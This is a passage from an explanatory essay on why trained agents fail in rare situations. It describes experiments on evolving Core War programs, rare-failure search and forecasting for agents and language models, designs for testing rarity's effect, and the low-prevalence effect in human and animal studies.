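If 300 lineages each have an independent 1% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is about 95%. Life can therefore be very robust even when nearly every lineage is fragile. A fleet of 300 identical cars lacks this protection because the cars all share the same weaknesses.

Other conclusions don't carry over. Mutation and drift erode an animal's unused abilities, but a company can store a model's weights unchanged indefinitely. Further training may overwrite old skills, but developers can test for that and go back to an earlier version. Extinction ends a lineage, whereas a driving model can crash in simulation thousands of times and improve each time. This gives training an advantage in preparing agents for dangers that developers can simulate, though natural selection can prepare them without anyone having to think of the dangers first.

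### Building the mechanism into training

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) supports the argument but proposes combining two processes. The first optimizes an agent for a well-defined goal. The second searches for novelty without a fixed goal and produces new solutions and objectives for the first to work on.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested the effect of a supply of new opponents in Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A language model proposed changes to the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the successful ones. When the researchers evolved a separate program against each of 294 opponents written by people, the evolved programs together could beat or tie almost every opponent. But the average one could beat or tie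 only 27.9% of them, so most had adapted narrowly to the opponent they trained against.

The researchers then ran the process in rounds, evolving each new program to defeat its predecessors. They tested the results against 317 human-written programs not used in this training. On average, programs from later rounds beat or tied with more of them, and one program beat or tied with 84.5%. Some of the gain may be due to the additional rounds of search behind later programs.

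This supports the idea that a changing set of opponents produces more general abilities. The evidence on diversity gives less support to Lehman and colleagues. Keeping a varied collection of programs within each round improved the search. But across 96 independent runs, the winners behaved more alike as they became more general, even though their code stayed different. Each run also followed a single line of descent, so the experiment did not test whether unforeseen events select robust lineages from among many.

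Such a test is difficult in practice because filtering agents in the real world requires letting some fail, which for self-driving cars would mean crashes. Failures in a simulator are harmless, but its developers decide what it can produce. Lehman and colleagues suggest training many different agents that all do well in ordinary conditions and discarding those that fail in unusual ones, which a language model could help invent. They admit that training directly on invented situations would still depend on anticipating what might happen.

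Another of their suggestions partly avoids this problem. Developers could train competing language models on text in the order people wrote it, and keep the ones that cope best with each later period. The pandemic would be truly unforeseen for a model trained only on text written through 2019, and the model's mistakes would hurt nobody.

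## How to test whether rarity causes a failure

Rarity causes a failure if the agent would have succeeded had the situation been more common, with all else equal. An experimenter who can retrain the agent can test this in four steps: measure how well the agent does in the rare situation, check that a similar agent can learn to handle it, change how often it occurs in training, and control for the other effects of that change.

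### Step 1: measure the tail

Before looking at the agent's failures, the experimenter groups situations by the features that affect which action is right and sorts the groups by how often they occur. The experimenter then tests the agent on each rare group, because random testing would use most trials on common situations.

In the falling-objects game, unseen passing trials make up 0.099% of random trials, so 100,000 random trials include only about 99 of them. If the agent succeeds in 20% of those, the standard error of that figure is

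√(0.20 × 0.80 / 99) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points, and the true rate could easily be 13% or 27%. Reducing the error to one point takes 1,600 unseen passing trials, which means about 1.6 million random ones. But a program can recognize these trials from the objects' starting positions and speeds. It can generate 1.6 million set-ups at little cost and run the agent only on the 1,600 that qualify.

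A test made up mostly of rare situations gives the wrong average, which weighting can correct. Importance sampling draws situations from a convenient distribution q instead of the natural distribution p, and multiplies each result by p/q:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × Cᵢ

Cᵢ is 1 if the agent fails in situation xᵢ and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose 500 of 1,000 test trials are unseen passing trials. Each unseen passing trial counts as about 0.002 of a trial, and each of the other 500 counts as about two. If the agent fails in 400 of the unseen passing trials and five of the others, its estimated failure rate at natural frequencies is about 1.1%.

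### Finding failures that nobody has described

Direct sampling works only if the experimenter knows which rare situations to look at. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) describes a way to search for others. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested agents that drove a simulated car and agents that kept a simulated human body standing. In the median case, the standing agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. A random test of 300,000 episodes, about as long as the agent's training, would have a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

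The researchers trained a second network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from given starting conditions. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so they used failures from earlier in its training. They then sampled many starting conditions and ran the agent on those the predictor rated most dangerous. In the median case, this method found a failure in 198 times fewer episodes than random testing on the driving task and 3,100 times fewer on the standing task.

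The same predictor helps to estimate how often an agent fails. If f(x) is the predicted chance of failure from starting conditions x, the test draws conditions in proportion to

p(x) × √f(x)

and corrects the result with importance weights. To come within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95% confidence, random testing took 11,000 episodes for driving and 510,000 for standing. The new method took 750 and 15,000, or about 14 and 34 times fewer.

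The method relies on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the predictor may direct testing away from that weakness, and the estimate will usually be too low. A simpler search, which replayed the starting conditions of past failures, found no failures in one standing agent, even though it still fell from other starting positions. Uesato and colleagues note that an agent can learn to handle the cases it practised and still have the weakness that made it fail in them.

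A list of failures from such a search can't show that rarity matters, because the search selected only situations where the agent failed. But the list can suggest a kind of situation to investigate. The experimenter can then define that kind without referring to whether the agent fails, and sample from its full range, including cases the agent handles well.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

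Developers test language models on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while users send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small sets of prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. Instead of only recording whether a prompt produced a harmful answer, they measured the probability P that it would, and converted this to a score:

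ψ = −log(−log P)

Among the highest-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to higher scores. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

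Their larger sets were at most 1,000 times the size of the small ones and contained the same kinds of prompt, so the results don't cover a change in what users ask. The method also measures rare behaviour, which can occur in common situations. For example, a model might give a harmful answer to a very common question once in a million tries. To show that rarity caused a failure, one would also need to know how often similar prompts occurred in training.

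Estimates become less reliable as events become rarer. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied small models and outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over input texts often found no text that triggered the output, so it estimated the probability as zero. Their alternative, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might become six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened.

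Parulekar and Liu applied this to the models' internal activity instead of their input text. Their approach often did better than the strongest existing method when underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally. The existing method tended to overestimate, so it did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit.

### Step 2: check that the agent could learn the task

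The next step is to train the same kind of network on the rare cases alone. If even one run succeeds, the agent's senses and capacity are sufficient for those cases. If the network keeps failing after long training, seeing the cases more often probably won't help, because the task may be too hard or the agent may lack information. However, the failures may also come from a poor training method.

But success after training only on rare cases can be misleading. Goldenberg and colleagues point out that an agent that always followed the object starting farther away would do well whenever that object lands first. An agent trained only on unseen passing trials could learn this rule without comparing the objects' speeds, and would then fail in the many trials where the closer object lands first. The experimenter should also train agents on an equal mixture of rare and common cases. If agents can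 handle either kind alone but not the mixture, they may lack the capacity for both or be unable to tell them apart.

### Step 3: change the frequency

The main test is to vary how often the situation appears in training, using several levels such as 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Two levels are not enough, because the effect may appear suddenly or even reverse. The CoinRun agents improved greatly when just 2% of levels had a randomly placed coin. Viruses evolved to infect a resistant host when their original host made up 0.1% or 1% of the bacteria, but not when it made up 10%.

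The experimenter should also swap which items are rare. Suppose that objects A and B are equally easy to recognize except that A is smaller. If A is always the rare one, its size and its rarity have the same apparent effect. Half the agents should therefore train with A rare and half with B rare:

effect of rarity = ½ [(A when common − A when rare) + (B when common − B when rare)]

The swap compares each object only with itself, so a fixed difference in difficulty cancels out. Reversing the task frequencies in the Labyrinth served the same purpose. A swap is less informative if making a situation common also changes the best action. For example, a fish surrounded by anglerfish should avoid every worm-like object, but a fish that rarely meets an anglerfish may do better to eat every worm-like object.

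Separating exposure count from exposure share takes more care, because

exposure count = exposure share × total experience

and it is impossible to change only one of these. Four training conditions can still show which matters more.

| Total episodes | Exposure share | Exposure count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1% | 100,000 |

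If only the count matters, agents in the two conditions with 10,000 encounters should do equally well. If only the share matters, agents that trained for 1 million episodes should do as well as those that trained for 10 million at the same share. Longer training also gives agents more practice in common situations, so researchers need to track performance there too.

Researchers can also test the effect of timing by giving every agent the same number of rare encounters and the same total amount of training, but placing the encounters early for some agents, late for others and throughout training for the rest. Agents that practice early may forget the response before the final test, and those that practice late may have to overcome an established habit. Testing the agents at several points during training can show whether an agent never learned the response or learned it and then lost it.

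### Step 4: add controls

When an agent improves after an experimenter adds a hand-picked rare case to its training, the improvement could come from the case's rarity or from the care taken in choosing it. A control group should receive a common case of similar difficulty, chosen with equal care and added at the same time and for just as long. If both groups improve by the same amount, the rarity of the added case did not cause the improvement.

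Each condition also needs many random seeds. Testing one agent on another 100,000 trials measures that agent more precisely, but says nothing about how a new run would turn out. Suppose that a fraction p₁ of runs succeed without the intervention and p₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

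runs. An improvement from 25% to 50% requires about 55 runs per group. One from 25% to 75% requires only about 12 by this formula, though it is less accurate for such small groups.

The experimenter should also record any drop in performance in common situations. If an agent improves in rare situations but gets worse in common ones, it may have too little capacity, or the two kinds of situation may call for conflicting responses. The table shows the results to expect if each explanation is the only cause.

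| Explanation | Training on rare cases alone | More rare cases in training | A larger network | More rare cases only at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little exposure | Success | Improvement, little loss elsewhere | Little change | No change |
| Intrinsic difficulty | Failure or slow learning | Little improvement | Possible improvement | No change |
| Too little capacity | Success if the rare cases fit | Improvement, losses elsewhere | Improvement | No change |
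| Conflict with a habit | Success | Improvement, possible losses in similar common cases | Little change, or worse | No change |
| Missing information | Failure unless one fixed action works | Improvement only through guessing or caution | No change | No change |
| Deliberate trade-off | Success | Improvement, losses elsewhere | No change | No change |
| Rarity at the time of decision | Success if the cases are common at test | Little change | Little change | Improvement |

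Real failures may have several causes, so the results may not match any single row. Too little exposure and a conflicting habit can be especially hard to separate, because more examples can remedy both. The pattern of errors can help, since an agent that follows a habit makes the same mistake each time, while one that has learned nothing about a situation may act more erratically. Raising the penalty for a failure can help identify a trade-off. If designers accepted the failure because preventing it was too expensive, they should then choose a different design.

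### The falling-objects experiment, redesigned

In the original experiment, adding one unseen passing trial early in training improved average performance on trials of that kind. A redesigned version could show whether the trial had to be of that kind. It would keep the ten-interneuron network, the 9,000 generations and the set of 30 trials, and compare three groups that differ in one trial:

- The baseline group gets an ordinary random trial.
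- The unseen passing group gets one unseen passing trial.
- The visible passing group gets a trial in which the fast object also starts farther away, but overtakes the slow one where the agent can see both.

The fast object starts farther away in 48% of random trials, and the passing is visible in nearly all of these. The experimenter would choose one of these trials on which the starting networks do as badly as on the unseen passing trial. The added trial would stay in the set for the whole run in all three groups, so that every group practised it for equally long.

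All three groups would start from the same 55 random populations. If the unseen passing group does better than the visible passing group on new unseen passing trials, the kind of trial matters. If both improve equally over the baseline, a well-chosen hard trial was enough. A fourth group could get a different unseen passing trial in each generation, because agents that repeatedly face one trial may learn only that one.

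A second experiment would vary how often unseen passing trials occur. A fixed set of 30 trials can't include them at anything near their natural frequency, so the program would draw 30 new trials in every generation. At the natural frequency, about 267 of the 270,000 trials in a run would be unseen passing trials. That is about 1,000 times as many as a population could expect to meet under the original schedule, although their share of random trials would be the same. In other groups, they would make up 0%, 1%, 10% or 50% of trials.

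To test whether timing matters, two more groups would each get one unseen passing trial per generation for 3,000 generations, one group at the start of the run and the other at the end.

Every final agent would face 1,600 new trials of each of three kinds: unseen passing, visible passing, and ordinary trials where the closer object lands first. An agent that had learned to always follow the farther object would do well in the first two tests and badly in the third. The program would also record which object each agent missed. If an agent usually caught the slow object and missed the fast one, it was probably still following whichever was closer.

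### When rarity affects the decision

A situation's frequency during a test, as well as in training, can affect how an agent responds, even if the agent learned to recognize it long ago. People, for example, miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this effect in visual search, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%.

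Missing rare targets can be a sensible way to avoid errors overall. Suppose that each image gives an observer some evidence about whether a target is present, and that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. To make the fewest errors, the observer should report a target only when the evidence favours it by more than

(1 − p)/p to 1

where p is the share of images with a target. That is 1 to 1 if half the images contain a target, but 99 to 1 if only 1% do.

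Signal detection theory separates an observer's ability from this kind of caution. It uses the hit rate H, the share of targets the observer reports, and the false alarm rate F, the share of other images in which the observer reports a target:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the observer is better at telling targets from other things, and a higher c means the observer needs more evidence before reporting a target. In the simplest version of the theory, an observer with a d′ of 2 who follows the best rule misses 16% of targets when p is 50% and 90% when p is 1%, even though the observer's ability is the same in both cases.

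*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was larger in studies that told people after every search whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average. More than half of the roughly 140 suitable comparisons the researchers found also lacked the data needed for the analysis.

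### Cancers that radiologists could find

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital specialists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The specialists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic when they read them in the laboratory, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

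The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so a change of criterion may not explain the whole difference. If only the criterion had changed, the specialists would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic instead of 30%. But with only 50 cancers, chance could explain that gap. The specialists also knew that no patient's treatment depended on the laboratory session, and the two settings differed in other ways.

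Showing an observer many rare cases in a row to measure performance on them makes those cases common during the test. In this study, an experimenter who used only the laboratory session would have concluded that the specialists missed 12% of cancers. For agents that remember earlier trials, rare cases have to appear at about their natural rate, as in the clinic, even though this takes far longer.

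### Why people miss what they can recognize

Rarity affects a search in more ways than by making people cautious. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked people to look for two rare letters, T and O, among similar shapes. They mixed in 50 extra searches that always contained a target and showed people where it was. When all the extra searches contained the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. The researchers varied which letter they used, so the letters' difficulty can't explain the result.

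In an experiment that tracked eye movements, four-fifths of the extra searches contained one of the letters. People tended to look first at shapes resembling that letter. The share of targets they missed because they never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. They examined about as many shapes as before, with no clear change in how often they looked at a target without recognizing it. The extra searches seem to have changed where people looked rather than how much evidence they demanded.

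Rarity may also make people less attentive. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering could explain most of the difference in miss rates between rare and common targets. The researchers still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect too, because models that included one often fitted almost as well as models that did not. They measured mind wandering but did not control it, so something else, such as tiredness, may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

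A simple way to test these explanations is to make one target rare while keeping targets common overall. *Avoiding potential pitfalls in visual search and eye-movement experiments* describes a design in which one target appears in 45% of trials and another in 5%, so half the trials contain a target and long empty stretches are uncommon. If people still miss the rarer target more often, boredom from empty trials is unlikely to be the main reason.

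People who already know what a T looks like would gain little from more practice at recognizing one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms. Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately with unequal rewards than with equal ones.

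### Separating learning from decision

To separate the two effects of rarity, an experimenter can vary the frequency in training and at test independently:

| | Rare at test | Common at test |
|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Common in training | Group 3 | Group 4 |

If the failure comes from learning, groups 1 and 2 should both do badly. If it comes from the decision, groups 1 and 3 should both do badly. If only group 1 does badly, either more training or more frequent cases at test can prevent the failure.

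The decision effect is easier to exclude for an AI model than for a person. The experimenter can keep the model's weights fixed and clear its memory after every trial, so it has no information about how often a situation has come up during the test. For a language model, this means starting a new conversation for each case. The experimenter can then present the same cases in one long conversation to see whether frequency at test matters. Frequency at test could not affect the falling-objects agent if the program reset the agent's neurons before every trial.

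A model with fixed weights can still be too cautious about reporting a target, because it may have learned in training that the target is unlikely. An experimenter can check this by lowering the amount of evidence the model needs to report a target until its false alarm rate matches that of a model trained on equal numbers of cases with and without the target. If the two models then have the same hit rate, the first had learned to recognize the target as well as the second. If the first still finds fewer targets, its training left it less able to recognize them.

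### Rare rewards that count for more

Rarity can also make an event more influential. In *Posterior parietal cortex mediates rarity-induced decision bias*, Sheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 people a task in which they heard one of four animal sounds and pressed a left or right button. For each sound, one button gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and every reward was the same size. Rewards from the worse button were rare, although none of the sounds or buttons were.

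Early in learning, people were more likely to repeat a choice after a rare payout than after a common one. This was a mistake because the same button would pay out only a fifth of the time. A simulated ideal learner did the opposite. People did not show this bias after rare failures to pay, which may have mattered less because they carried no penalty.

Mice that worked for water showed the same bias, and it grew stronger as the share of rare outcomes fell from 20% to 10% and then 5%. The effect of a common reward faded over the following trials, but the effect of a rare reward lasted or grew. Mice also became more likely to abandon a choice after a rare punishment, most clearly when the share was 10% or 5%. As the mice mastered the task, they sometimes overcame the bias.

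The researchers also used light to silence the posterior parietal cortex, a part of the mice's brains. Silencing it during the sound and choice on rare trials removed the bias, but silencing it when the reward arrived did not. The bias therefore depended on activity in this region before the mouse could know that the trial was rare. Recordings showed that rare rewards altered the region's activity during later choices.

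In these results, a single rare event changed behaviour more than a single common one did. The usual weighting argument, that a situation influences learning in proportion to its frequency, does not predict this. The rare events were also exceptions to a rule the animals were learning, so surprise may have contributed as well as rarity. Either way, the number of exposures does not fully measure experience. Experimenters can test for such differences by comparing an agent's choices just before and just after one encounter, then repeating the comparison with the encounter made more or less frequent.

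### Counterparts in biology

Researchers can run close equivalents of most of the training tests on organisms that breed quickly. They can vary how often a condition occurs and use separate populations, like the 12 in the long-running *E. coli* experiment, for the same purpose as random seeds. Evolving a population in the rare condition alone can show whether the species can adapt to it. Exposing another population to an unrelated stress equally often controls for the effects of stress in general. Researchers can also vary the population size while keeping the condition's frequency fixed. This changes how many individuals encounter the condition, much as longer training changes how many times an agent encounters it.

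An animal's tail performance is harder to measure repeatedly. An experimenter can show a bird a model cuckoo egg or expose a bettong to a fox's scent, but the animal may learn from each test, and the experimenter can't erase its memory afterwards. Testing each animal only once avoids this problem but requires many animals. Testing survival in deadly situations would mean killing some of them, so researchers usually measure wariness instead. Searches that need thousands of trials with the same unchanged agent are practical only in simulation.

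Biologists also have no close counterpart to enlarging a network while leaving everything else alone, because a species with a bigger brain also differs in its body, diet and history. They can't repeat the evolution of long-lived wild animals at all. They can change what an animal meets during its life, as they did by releasing bettongs among a few cats, but they can't change how often its ancestors met cats, so they have to compare populations instead.
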